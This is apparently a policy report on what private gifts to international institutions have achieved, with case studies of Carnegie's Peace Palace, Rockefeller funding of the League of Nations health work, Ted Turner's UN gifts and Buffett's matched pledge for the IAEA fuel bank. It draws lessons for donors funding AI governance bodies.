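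Gray attributes zombie organisations to staffing, because good people avoid unpleasant postings and can't do much if member states must approve everything. Gray measured the appeal of each headquarters city by the extra pay the US State Department offers its employees for living there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown. Organisations in less appealing cities, and those whose officials had less power to act on their own, were more likely to be zombies.

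A sceptic would reply that governments that don't want an organisation to work will put it somewhere unattractive and give it no power. Gray responds with the example of the Caribbean Community, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana. When the members chose the city, Guyana was about as well off as they were, and the crime and poverty that now deter applicants came later. The example answers the point about location reasonably well, but it does less to explain why some officials have more power than others.

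A private donor can act on this research more easily than on most of the rest, because a founding gift can influence location and salaries. But the donor would have to look for different symptoms, since a zombie AI panel might meet every month and publish every year without any official using its work. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which is cheap and needs no formula for trade. This comparison would detect a panel that was slowing down, but not a busy one that everybody ignored.

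Research also links independence to better performance. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall assembled the first quantitative data on how well international organisations perform, and found that those whose staff could set policy with less interference from states performed better. Lall argues that states using organisations for narrow national ends are a bigger obstacle than officials pursuing their own agendas, whom critics often blame. A later, larger version of this research covered 54 organisations, combining ratings from six donor evaluators with a survey of senior officials. It also concluded that founding rules can't reliably secure independence, which depends more on the kind of work an organisation does and the outside allies it works with.

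The main weakness of the ratings is that they come from governments. As Lall explains in *Assessing International Organizations*, a government's ratings are public, use a common scale and cover every organisation that regularly gets substantial money from it. So the people grading an organisation are also paying for it, and may mark it down if it ignores their wishes. A body that lives on private money might never be graded. Nor is a secretariat fully independent if it escapes its members' control by depending on one foundation, because it must then consider that foundation's wishes.

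### How often governments change what they do

The largest body of evidence on governance outcomes concerns treaties. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project that searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 statistical evaluations of treaties. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman's colleague Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of the 224 evaluations gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

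According to Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

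That title overstates the evidence. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and the analysis covers only the 53 that researchers happened to evaluate quantitatively. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties outside trade and finance either haven't worked or haven't been studied rigorously enough to show that they did.

The way the team combined the studies may also favour trade. To compare results as different as tariffs and torture, it converted each one to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 10% with a standard error of 2 points, and another cuts pollution by 10% with a standard error of 8. The effects are the same size, but the trade treaty scores 5 and the pollution treaty 1.25, and only a score of about 2 or more counts as statistically significant. Customs offices record trade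 between most pairs of countries every year, while data on secret weapons and police abuse are less complete. Better data could therefore explain some of the gap between trade and everything else. The trade result is also disputed, since the first statistical study of whether World Trade Organization membership raises trade found no significant effect, and economists have argued about the question ever since.

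Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to improve a treaty's results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The team had planned to compare treaties by enforcement in its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it didn't pick the result afterwards from many comparisons. But governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case their intentions would explain the results attributed to enforcement.

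Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better. Treaties from UN agencies had no measurable effect, while those from economic organisations such as the OECD did. This is discouraging for the UN's AI work, although economic organisations mostly negotiate trade and finance agreements, which did well anyway.

Studies found the largest effects when governments signed a treaty and much smaller ones when they ratified it. Hoffman reports that they found none when it came into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating may change how governments behave. If so, a donor who pays for talks could see results before a treaty binds anyone. But a government that is already changing course is also more likely to sign, which would produce the same pattern.

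A privately funded AI body usually won't be able to punish anyone. It can publish, advise and report, which is closer to the transparency and oversight that made no measurable difference in treaties. That should lower a donor's expectations of a governance outcome. But the donor can't use the treaty results to estimate the odds of success, because a scientific report is much cheaper than a treaty and may persuade a company directly, without any government acting.

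### What nobody has measured about private money

Hardly any of this research isolates the effect of philanthropic money. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out budgets because comparing one from the 1860s with one from the 1990s would mean little. Neither Gray nor Debre and Dijkstra included a variable for who paid. Lall's ratings cover organisations that governments fund, and the treaty studies measure a treaty's effects regardless of who paid for the talks. Statistical studies of the vaccine alliance Gavi and research on earmarked money come closer, but the former cover only one organisation and the latter only one feature of gifts.

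The gap would be hard to close. Researchers would need a fair number of otherwise similar international bodies, some with a large private donor and some without, and donors don't choose at random. Their money will look more effective than it is if they prefer promising bodies, and less effective if they step in when governments are pulling out, as often happens. For now, anyone who wants to know what private gifts achieve has to go through them one at a time, asking what governments were doing before the gift and what they did after it.

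## Giving to an organisation that already exists

The simplest institution-building gift goes to a body that governments have already created. The donor doesn't have to wait for a treaty, and the body usually has staff who know what they would do with more money. But governments have already set the mandate, so a gift can expand the body's work but rarely changes what its members allow it to do. Andrew Carnegie, the Rockefellers and Ted Turner all made gifts of this kind.

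### Carnegie's palace for a court

In 1899 a peace conference in The Hague founded the Permanent Court of Arbitration, where states can settle disputes without fighting. It has a small office and a list of available arbitrators rather than sitting judges. It heard its first case in 1902, before it had a building of its own.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *History of the Peace Palace* credits the founding states with the decision to build the palace. Other accounts describe a search for a donor. According to the Peace Palace Library, the Russian diplomat Frederic de Martens first suggested asking Carnegie, the steel magnate, and later got Andrew White, the American ambassador in Berlin, to take up the idea. White went to stay at Carnegie's castle in Scotland. According to EBSCO's *Hague Peace Palace*, Carnegie didn't mention the palace until the last day of the visit, when he agreed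 to pay for it if the Dutch government approved.

In April 1903 Carnegie gave $1.5 million (about $43 million in today's money, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York) for a courthouse and a library of international law. The Dutch government supplied the land, and builders worked on the palace from 1907 to 1913. Carnegie's deed, quoted in the Carnegie Medal of Philanthropy's *Carnegie Foundation*, created a foundation to maintain the building "in perpetuity". A century later that foundation had nearly 50 staff. The gift gave Carnegie no part in the court's cases.

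The building proved more useful than anyone had foreseen in 1903. The League of Nations' world court moved in when it opened in 1922, and its successor, the UN's International Court of Justice, has sat there since 1946. Carnegie had funded neither court, but both needed a courtroom and a law library, which were already available in The Hague.

Carnegie expected much more, and stated in his deed that the arbitration court "must ultimately banish war". In July 1914, less than a year after the palace opened, Serbia offered to submit its dispute with Austria-Hungary to the tribunal at The Hague, but Austria-Hungary declared war instead. The court could hear only disputes that both sides agreed to bring, and a better building didn't change that.

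On the five levels, Carnegie's gift reached output, since courts have decided cases in the Peace Palace for more than a century. The governance outcomes are due to the states that signed treaties accepting those courts. Without Carnegie, the judges would have sat somewhere else, perhaps in another city, with much the same powers.

### Rockefeller money at the League of Nations

The League of Nations had a Health Organisation with wide duties and a small budget. The United States, the richest country, never joined the League and so paid no dues. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy built on an oil fortune, helped fund the organisation from 1922. Weinding (2000) notes in *La Fundación Rockefeller y el Organismo de Salud* that the foundation was already financing so much health work abroad that few countries went without its grants after the First World War.

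The Foundation earmarked part of the money for an "epidemiological intelligence service", an office that collected reports of outbreaks and published health statistics. *The Language of Health Administrations* explains that the office gave the Foundation a way to collect figures from many countries. The Foundation was also paying for a public health school at Johns Hopkins University and a medical college in Peking, but neither offered this. Most governments considered their figures too sensitive to share with one another, but they could send them to the League's office because it was neutral. The office also opened a bureau in Singapore, which passed on news of plague and cholera in Asian ports by telegraph and radio.

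Another grant paid for exchanges in which groups of public health officers travelled abroad to see how other countries ran their services. Hundreds took part during the 1920s. They then returned to the ministries that the League relied on for its reports, which probably improved the reporting.

Historians usually put the Foundation's share of the Health Organisation's budget at between a third and a half, depending on the year. If the Foundation had withdrawn its money, whole programmes could have closed. The League's members could have paid for the work themselves, but the Foundation's grants may have reduced the pressure on them to do so.

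Barona (2021), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the League of Nations*, describes the Foundation and the League as the cornerstone of international action between the wars on epidemics, malnutrition, infant mortality and standards for medicines and diet. This work clearly counts as an output of the gift. Arguably the gift also produced a governance outcome, because governments began sending in figures they had kept to themselves. That outcome was only partly new, since treaties had already obliged many of them to report plague and cholera before 1914. The money improved reporting under this accepted duty and extended it to more diseases.

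The League failed to prevent war and closed in 1946, but its health work continued. WHO took over the League's disease reporting, including a weekly bulletin started in 1926, and its work on standards for medicines. The Rockefeller Foundation attended WHO's founding conference as an observer. WHO's *The Rockefeller Foundation* adds that the Foundation's campaigns against hookworm, malaria and yellow fever became models for WHO's eradication campaigns.

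The Rockefeller family also helped to house the UN. In December 1946, while delegates were still arguing over which city to choose, John D. Rockefeller Jr. offered $8.5 million for the site in Manhattan, which settled the matter within days. The UN then built its headquarters with an interest-free loan from the American government. By 2002 the buildings were so outdated that a General Assembly committee recommended a refurbishment costing an estimated $1.05 billion, according to Global Policy Forum's *Chronology of the UN Financial Situation*. That is more than 120 times Rockefeller's gift, ignoring inflation. Member states had to pay for the work, whereas Carnegie's deed had named someone to maintain the building he funded.

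### Why Turner's billion could not pay the American debt

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, announced in September 1997 that he would give $1 billion to UN causes over ten years. He had told the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, only hours earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Turner Makes Pledge to U.N. of $1 Billion*. Preston's *The Long View* (2008) reports that the sum was about a third of his wealth.

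The United States then owed the UN about $1 billion in dues. Turner's first idea was to buy the debt at a discount, then go to Jesse Helms, the senator who was blocking payment, and threaten to sue. He told the Los Angeles Times that his financial advisers recommended against it (*U.N. Praises Infusion of Cash, Confidence*).

Ted Turner could not have bought the United States' unpaid UN dues and sued to collect them. Unpaid dues are an obligation between a state and the UN, and they aren't traded like bonds. Only states can bring cases at the International Court of Justice. If Turner had paid the American bill himself, Congress would have kept its money, and other governments would have learned that a state can stop paying and wait for a rich person to step in.

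Press reports have often given a different reason, that the UN cannot take money from individuals. The Los Angeles Times attributed this supposed rule to the Charter in 1997, and *At a UN celebration for Ted Turner* (Lederer, 2026) says that only governments can give. The Charter contains no such ban, and the UN had accepted Rockefeller's gift in 1946. But the UN was not used to handling anything close to $1 billion from one person, and it had no office ready to receive the money.

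### A foundation on one side and a fund on the other

Turner and the UN each set up a body to deal with the other. In early 1998 Turner's side incorporated the United Nations Foundation, a public charity under American law with Timothy Wirth, a former senator, as its president. A sister charity, the Better World Fund, could pay for work outside the UN. In March Annan created the UN Fund for International Partnerships (UNFIP), a trust fund inside the UN that would receive the foundation's grants and pass them to UN agencies. The foundation approved its first grants in May, eight months after the pledge, and the two sides signed a formal agreement in June.

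Toepler and Mard, in *The Role of Philanthropy within the United Nations System*, describe how grants were approved. The foundation's board chose the broad subjects. Groups of officials from the relevant UN agencies, with a few outside experts, then worked out what the money could usefully do in each subject, and agencies submitted proposals. An advisory board at UNFIP, under the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, decided which proposals to recommend, and the foundation's board made the final decision. In the summer round of 2000, UNFIP considered 34 proposals, its advisory board endorsed 32, and the foundation approved 29 (United Nations, 2001).

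Under the agreement, the money was meant to supplement the UN's normal funding, so the foundation paid for new projects and not for the running costs of UN agencies. It also avoided peacekeeping and disaster relief, which Wirth considered the job of governments, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ted Turner Maps Out His Sphere of Influence* reports.

Between 1998 and 2004 the foundation and its partners put roughly $570 million into projects. Toepler and Mard calculate that 42% went to children's health, 24% to women and population, 22% to the environment, 6% to peace, security and human rights, and the rest to other work. The projects ranged from polio vaccination in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to clearing invasive species from the Galapagos Islands.

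### How long the money took

Turner's wealth was mostly in shares of AOL Time Warner, the media company that had absorbed his own. After the shares collapsed, cutting his fortune from $8 billion to $1.6 billion, he said in December 2002 that he would pay the remaining $500 million over ten years instead of five, according to Global Policy Forum's chronology. By mid-2008 he had paid $692 million. The new deadline was 2015, 18 years after the pledge.

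The fall did fairly little harm to the foundation, but Preston reports that Turner's environmental charity had to lay off half its staff and stop making grants for a year. The fall also cut his giving to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity he had helped to found. A UN agency that had hired permanent staff on the original timetable would have been in financial trouble by 2003. A pledge of AI shares could lose value in the same way.

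Turner had meant the foundation to close after ten years, but the slower payments led it to look for other donors. By late 2002 it had attracted $150 million from them, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Support Extends Life of United Nations Fund* (2002). It later decided to become permanent and planned to put about $170 million of Turner's money into an endowment. Its chief operating officer told Preston that the hardest part of fundraising would be convincing Americans that a billionaire's foundation needed their help.

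### How much it drew in

By the end of 2015 UNFIP had allocated about $1.4 billion to projects, according to the United Nations (2016). Of this, $450 million came from Turner and $960 million from other donors, or a little over two dollars for each of his.

These figures also mean that less than half of the billion-dollar pledge had gone to UN projects through the channel set up for it. Some of the difference went into the endowment, the foundation's running costs, its campaigning in Washington and grants outside the UN, but the public totals don't break down the remainder. The announced size of a gift is therefore a poor guide to how much the named organisation will receive.

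Lederer quotes Turner's daughter as saying that other donors had added another $3 billion by 2026. This figure is higher, but it covers ten more years and probably includes money that never passed through UNFIP, so the two totals don't necessarily conflict.

Neither total shows how much the other donors would have given anyway. By the end of 2000, the Gates Foundation had given $50 million for polio through Turner's foundation and UNFIP, which was nearly all the outside money in the children's health programme. Gates was already a major funder of vaccines, and the service club Rotary International had been raising money to fight polio since the 1980s. Much of this money would surely have reached WHO and UNICEF by another route. Turner's foundation made giving to the UN simpler, which has some value, but it didn't bring in two additional dollars for each dollar it gave.

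### What the auditors found

UN auditors have examined the fund several times. The Board of Auditors complained early on that agencies took too long to submit their project documents, so in 2000 UNFIP ruled that a project would lose its money if the paperwork didn't arrive within 120 days of approval. The UN's internal auditors, OIOS, found in their *Audit of the management of the United Nations Fund for International Partnerships* (2016) that staff had generally followed the guidelines but that project proposals needed more detailed costs. The fund carried out both of their recommendations.

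By the time of a separate, more damaging audit, UNFIP belonged to a larger UN Office for Partnerships, which dealt with many other donors. The audit found that this office had accepted $60,000 from a foundation without any background check, according to the Macau Daily Times' *Audit finds UN deficiencies linked to alleged bribery case*. Prosecutors later accused the foundation's leader of helping to bribe John Ashe, a former president of the General Assembly. Turner's money was not involved, but the office that grew out of his gift had become careless about whom it dealt with.

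Audits track spending and don't show whether fewer children died. The evidence on health results comes mostly from the foundation's own claims, some of which are generous. In Alliance magazine's *I think the impact we're able to make with the UN*, Turner lists a 99% fall in polio among the results the foundation and its partners helped achieve. People usually measure that fall from 1988, and most of it came before the foundation made its first grant. The measles campaign is a better example of the foundation's effect. Preston reports that deaths in Africa fell by 90% during a joint effort by the foundation, the American Red Cross, UNICEF, WHO and others. The foundation deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

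Judged as health and development funding, the gift produced its intended output and helped lower the risks from disease. Rules that governments changed because of those projects are much harder to find.

### The $34 million that helped to close a deal

Turner got closer to his original aim in 2000, with a far smaller sum. Under the 1999 Helms-Biden law, Congress had agreed to pay $926 million of the American debt to the UN in three instalments. Before releasing most of the money, it wanted the UN to cut the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. Other countries would have to pay more, and the General Assembly had to agree on the new shares by the end of 2000.

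The cut left a gap in the 2001 budget that other countries' increases could not yet fill. Turner offered $34 million to cover that year, and the Assembly approved the new shares on December 23. The American share of peacekeeping costs also fell in stages from 31% to about 27%. South Korea, Brazil and Singapore agreed to larger dues, according to the Christian Science Monitor, and Russia and China accepted small increases, according to Global Policy Forum.

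The payment also avoided the problem that had stopped Turner in 1997, which was that a private person could not take over a state's dues. In September 2001 he handed over a cheque for just over $31 million made out to the US State Department, which could then pay the UN.

Accounts differ on how much Turner's offer mattered. Annan said at the handover that the deal would probably have been impossible without Turner, according to UN News' *Annan welcomes new US envoy as Ted Turner brings cheque* (2001). Speakers at such ceremonies tend to praise donors, but CBS News also called the offer key to the agreement. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador who led the negotiations, gave more weight to fear of failure. In USINFO (2000), a US government news service, he said that what drove the process was that "we were facing defeat", since the UN had never before missed its budget deadline.

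Holbrooke had been lobbying other governments for more than a year, and several made concessions that cost them far more than $34 million over time. Turner's offer completed an agreement that other people had negotiated. Someone else might have found the money, but the offer was worth much more than $34 million because only days were left and it needed no parliament's approval.

Congress authorised the second instalment, $582 million, only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Washington badly wanted allies. UN News' *Annan welcomes US approval of $582 million payment to UN* (2001) reports that Annan thanked Turner for this as well. The attacks probably did more to speed up the approval, though the new shares were a precondition.

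Even with those deductions, the $34 million did more to change governance than the $1 billion. The General Assembly changed a rule, the United States paid much of what it owed, and more than 25 years later the American share is still 22%. No single project the foundation funded has a comparable result.

It is debatable whether the change was a good one. The deal rescued the UN's finances by giving the United States most of what it wanted after it had withheld its dues. Canada's ambassador had called the American tactics "blackmail" in 1997. Every year, other members now cover the three percentage points of the budget that the United States no longer pays, which would come to about $100 million in 2026.

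The two gifts weren't really independent, either. By 2000 Turner had worked with the UN for three years, which is probably why his offer was taken seriously. Since 1999 the foundation's sister charity had also funded the Better World Campaign, which lobbied Congress to settle the debt. Toepler and Mard credit the campaign with a role in the improvement that followed but admit that its effect is hard to gauge. Anthropic's proposed fund rules out lobbying, so it couldn't copy this part of the strategy.

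### Partnership or private influence

Admirers of the $1 billion gift go further and claim that it turned the UN into an organisation that routinely works with companies and foundations. Will Kennedy, an official at UNFIP, told Preston that public-private partnerships had been "really just rhetoric" ten years earlier but had since become mainstream. According to Toepler and Mard, this happened because the foundation preferred joint proposals, which gave UN agencies that normally competed a reason to write them, and because outside donors could see a working route into the UN system. Other donors' share of the money going through UNFIP rose from 20% in 2000 to 33% in 2003.

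But when Annan took office in 1997, before Turner's gift, he said that the UN had to work with foundations and the private sector, according to Alliance magazine. The UN was also short of cash, largely because the United States owed it money. It would most likely have turned to private donors anyway, and Turner's gift let it do so several years sooner.

Many UN officials were deeply worried at first that the money would give Turner undue influence. Preston reports that much of this worry had faded by 2008. Campaigners outside the UN were harsher and published attacks such as *Co-Opting the UN*, but their main target was the UN's dealings with large companies. Toepler and Mard argue that the foundation escaped these disputes because of its board's standing. Its members included a former head of WHO. The foundation commented on a draft of their chapter, which may have made the chapter less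 critical.

Turner certainly influenced where the money went. Amir Dossal, who ran UNFIP and helped to shape the agreement, recalls in SDG News' *Remembering Ted Turner* that the priorities reflected Turner's convictions, the wisdom of his then wife, Jane Fonda, and the views of his children. No government had voted for these priorities. The allocations also varied too sharply to be a basis for hiring permanent staff. Children's health received 55% of the money in 1999, 8% in 2000 and 60% in 2003.

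There is much less evidence that Turner controlled the UN itself. He chose subjects the UN already worked on, UN officials designed the projects, and UNFIP reported the grants to the General Assembly. Critics are right that a private board was deciding which UN projects went ahead. Their case that it changed what governments decided is weaker, except over the dues, where Turner's role was public and the governments voted.

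Turner also had little to gain commercially, since a measles campaign would not affect AOL Time Warner's share price. An AI company could not make that defence if its fund chose the subjects and approved each safety project.

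## Making a gift depend on government money and votes

Turner's $34 million had such a large effect in 2000 because governments were about to vote on the UN's dues. A donor can create similar pressure from the start by making a matched pledge, and can also require a vote. The best-documented pledge of this kind helped pay for a uranium reserve owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. The investor Warren Buffett backed the pledge with $50 million in 2006, and governments added about $106 million. The reserve has been full since December 2019, but there is no sign that any country has drawn on it.

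### Why anyone wanted a fuel bank

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that reactors and bombs depend on. Most reactors need fuel with 3% to 5%, so an enrichment plant has to raise the share. Bombs typically need about 90%, and the same plant can reach that level with fairly small changes.

Most countries with reactors buy their enriched uranium abroad. A government that fears losing its supply in a political dispute can reasonably argue for building its own enrichment plant, but a government that wants the option of a bomb can make the same argument. A fuel bank would weaken that argument, because a country cut off by its supplier could buy from a reserve that no supplier controls and would not need to enrich uranium itself.

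President Eisenhower proposed something similar in 1953. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, took up the problem again in 2003, and by 2007 there were 13 proposals for guaranteeing fuel supplies (Kessler and Mathews 2008, *Issues Associated with IAEA Involvement in Assured Nuclear Fuel Supply Arrangements*), but the agency still had no uranium to offer.

### Buffett's terms

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an American charity that Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn led together. NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017) recounts that Buffett, who advised the charity, had encouraged Nunn to bring him "a big idea" for reducing nuclear danger. Nunn proposed a fuel bank. Opening it with enough low-enriched uranium to refuel a large reactor three times would cost an estimated $150 million.

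Nunn announced the offer at the IAEA in September 2006. NTI would give $50 million if the agency approved the reserve and one or more member states contributed another $100 million. NTI left the agency to decide where to put the reserve and which countries could use it.

Nunn first suggested that governments match the gift one to one. Buffett insisted on two to one, because he wanted them to show their support with money as well as speeches. He also set a two-year deadline. Without one, governments would have had no reason to hurry, and money from those that pledged early could have sat idle for years. But Buffett knew that governments are slow, so he was willing to extend the deadline if NTI's staff could show progress. He granted three one-year extensions.

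Governments took two and a half years to meet the match.

| Government donor | Pledge | When | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $49.54 million | December 2007 | $49.5 million |
| Norway | $5 million | February 2008 | $54.5 million |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | $10 million | August 2008 | $64.5 million |
| European Union | Up to €24.4 million (about $31 million) | December 2008 | About $96 million |
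| Kuwait | $10 million | March 2009 | About $106 million |

When the original deadline arrived in September 2008, governments had pledged less than two thirds of the $100 million. If Buffett had enforced it, he would have ended a project that was six months from raising the full amount. But a two-year limit would have put little pressure on governments if they had known they would get five years. Making each extension depend on evidence of progress was a sensible compromise, because nobody could count on getting one.

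The table also shows a weakness of all-or-nothing matching. Kuwait's $10 million carried the total past the threshold, so it did far more for the project than it would have done alone. That helps a donor find the last contributor, but it also gives governments a reason to wait to see whether others pay. The fuel bank avoided a standoff because the United States went first with nearly half of the match. Members of Congress had introduced bills to fund the American share in 2007, and the Bush administration supported the idea.

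### The arithmetic of a matched pledge

Let *p* be the probability that governments meet both conditions before the pledge expires. Then:

- the donor's expected spending is *p* × $50 million
- the expected size of the fund is *p* × $150 million

If *p* is 50%, the donor expects to spend $25 million but will actually pay either $50 million or nothing. If the donor pays, the project has its full $150 million. An unconditional gift in 2006 would have cost Buffett $50 million whatever governments did, and the IAEA would have had a third of the money it needed and no permission to buy uranium.

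In the summer of 2010, with the government money in place, Nunn estimated a 50% chance that the board would approve the bank within a year. The pledge had about a year left, so Buffett's expected spending was about $25 million. A month later Nunn raised the odds of a breakthrough that year to 60%, which would raise the expected spending to $30 million. A donor can do the same calculation each time an extension comes up.

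The formula leaves out the cost of getting governments to agree. NTI's president, Charles Curtis, and a vice president, Corey Hinderstein, spent months meeting delegations whose votes were uncertain, and other staff had worked on the proposal since before 2006. NTI's account gives no figure for this work. Suppose it cost $1 million a year for four years. NTI would have spent that $4 million even if the pledge had failed, so the expected cost would be *p* × $50 million plus $4 million. The less likely a pledge is to succeed, the larger the share of its expected cost the formula misses. Staff would account for about 14% of the $29 million total with *p* at 50%, and 44% of $9 million with *p* at 10%.

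A donor also has to keep the money available while waiting for governments to match it. Buffett could invest the $50 million in the meantime, but he couldn't promise it to anyone else. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares should set aside cash or bonds at the start, because the shares could fall, as Turner's did.

A higher matching ratio raises more money if governments meet it, but makes them less likely to do so. Raising the match on a $50 million gift from one-to-one to two-to-one increases the total from $100 million to $150 million. The expected total still rises if the higher demand cuts the chance of success by less than a third, for example from 75% to 55%. For the fuel bank, two-to-one was preferable simply because $100 million would not have covered the estimated cost.

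Finally, governments might have given some of the matching money anyway, as many of the later donors to Turner's foundation would have, or they may have taken it from other work against nuclear weapons. Even so, Buffett's pledge was probably the main reason the money was raised. The IAEA had discussed such ideas for decades without raising the money, and it is hard to see why Kuwait or Norway would have paid for a uranium reserve in those years without a match to complete.

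### How the bank got its votes

Buffett's second condition was harder to meet than the first. The IAEA's board has 35 member governments, and many of those from developing countries suspected that the bank was a first step towards stopping them from enriching uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology. In June 2009, three months after Kuwait's pledge, these members stalled the plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009) described the plan as "in critical condition" and reported that India had led the opposition.

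The suspicion had some basis. Hamad Alkaabi, the UAE's ambassador, told NTI that the bank may have suffered from mistrust of fuel supply proposals that would have required countries to give up enrichment. NTI was also an American charity asking an organisation of governments to take on a new job. Curtis and Hinderstein had passes to the board's December 2010 meeting but listened to an audio feed in an empty office elsewhere in the building, so that nobody could accuse them of intruding.

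The board approved the bank on December 3, 2010, by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and one member absent. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010). Pakistan did not vote.

This was a better result than a similar plan had achieved a year earlier. In November 2009 the board voted 23 to eight, with three abstentions, to approve a reserve that Russia would own and pay for. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* (2009) lists Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela among the eight opponents, so at least four governments went from voting against one fuel bank to abstaining on another. Seats on the board rotate, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

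Months of lobbying and a large concession helped the fuel bank win the IAEA board's approval. Under the board's resolution, countries' rights to build or expand their own enrichment plants "shall remain intact", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*, which reported from a copy of the document. A country can therefore draw on the bank while building its own enrichment plant, which the bank was supposed to make unnecessary.

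The board also kept the entry requirements low. A country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA inspect all its declared nuclear material, and the board must not be considering any problem with how that agreement is working. The country doesn't need an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that helps inspectors look for activities a government has not declared. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, attributes the minimal requirements to sceptical board members, but points out that supporters also had a reason to accept them, since a reserve open to more countries might persuade more of them to do without enriching uranium themselves.

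### Nine more years to deliver the uranium

Both conditions were now met, but the bank had no site. Kazakhstan, which had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, was the only country that formally offered to host it. Kazakhstan and the IAEA took nearly three and a half years to negotiate an agreement. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on the bank until 2012, attributes the delay to inexperience on both sides and to the agency's own demands. In July 2014 Nunn resorted to publishing an article in the New York Times that urged both sides to finish.

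Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed an agreement in August 2015. Kazakhstan agreed to build the storage building and pay for keeping the uranium there, and the IAEA pays it one euro a year. The agency also needed agreements with Russia and China to move the uranium across their territory. The building opened in August 2017, the agency signed purchase contracts in 2018, and the first 32 cylinders arrived on October 17, 2019. Another 28 cylinders completed the stock of 90 tonnes that December.

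The IAEA originally expected to open the bank by the end of 2014. The project took 13 years from Buffett's offer to the first delivery. Raising the match and winning the vote took only about four of those years. The other nine came after governments had met his conditions, when a matched pledge no longer puts pressure on anyone.

Writing for the US Department of Energy in 2008, Kessler and Mathews warned that some of the proposed fuel schemes would give the IAEA jobs it lacked the skills to do, for too little gain in security of supply. They also doubted that the agency should own uranium, because it would then have to inspect itself. The fuel for the bank was the largest purchase in the agency's history. The secretariat had to resist some supplier countries that wanted a veto over who could receive their uranium, because a veto would have defeated the bank's purpose.

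Rauf supported the bank but thought its donors were careless. In 2010 the board had asked for a detailed financial and administrative plan, and five years later Rauf could find no sign that the secretariat had supplied one. When asked about the purchase, the secretariat cited confidentiality, and donors didn't press for answers. Rauf proposed that the donors call for an independent audit.

A donor could guard against this by paying in stages, for example a fifth when governments approve the body, a fifth when a host country signs and the rest when the body is ready to spend it. The last payment should arrive before the body has to sign large contracts, though, because the IAEA could hardly have signed contracts worth more than $100 million if a donor might still withhold the money.

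Russia's reserve is an uncomfortable comparison. By December 2010, about a year after the board's vote, it was full and ready, with 120 tonnes of uranium. Russia already had the uranium, the site and the staff, and needed no outside money.

### Whether the bank has made a difference

Buffett's gift reached the first three of the five levels of success: the agency accepted the money, the bank operates, and it holds the uranium its founders wanted. The fourth level would be a country deciding not to enrich uranium because of the bank.

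The host plant's spokeswoman said no country had asked for the uranium since 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank still held 90 tonnes in May 2026, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (2026).

That doesn't in itself mean the bank has failed. In 2010 the IAEA's secretariat described it as "designed to be used rarely", according to Arms Control Today. NTI argues that the bank will have succeeded if a country feels secure enough to give up on enrichment and then buys all its fuel on the ordinary market. Such a country would never appear in the bank's records, so any evidence of this success would be in national energy policy.

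There is no documented case there either. The UAE comes closest, since it ruled out enrichment and gave the bank $10 million. But Alkaabi explained the gift by saying the bank fitted the UAE's existing policy of buying fuel on the international market. That policy can hardly have depended on the bank, which received its first uranium 11 years after the UAE's pledge.

Critics had predicted this. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2013), a report by the US Congress's auditors, drew on interviews with 15 experts and with officials from 16 countries. Officials from two of the countries called the bank "a solution looking for a problem", because several reliable suppliers already sold reactor fuel. American officials said it would probably never be used. GAO didn't choose its interviewees at random, so their views can't be assumed to represent all governments. But their reasoning about the market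 is sound, because the bank holds three reloads of fuel and Rauf estimates that the market supplies more than 380 a year.

The countries that cause the most concern are the least likely to use the bank. Iran could not use it because it had violated safeguards, and it distrusted the idea. Robert Einhorn, a proliferation expert at the Brookings Institution, said in BuzzFeed News' *The World’s First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals* that the bank would very probably not have discouraged Iran from enriching uranium. A government that wants the option of a bomb can always say it needs energy independence. Harvey likewise concludes that a state seeking enrichment for prestige or weapons will "remain unconstrained".

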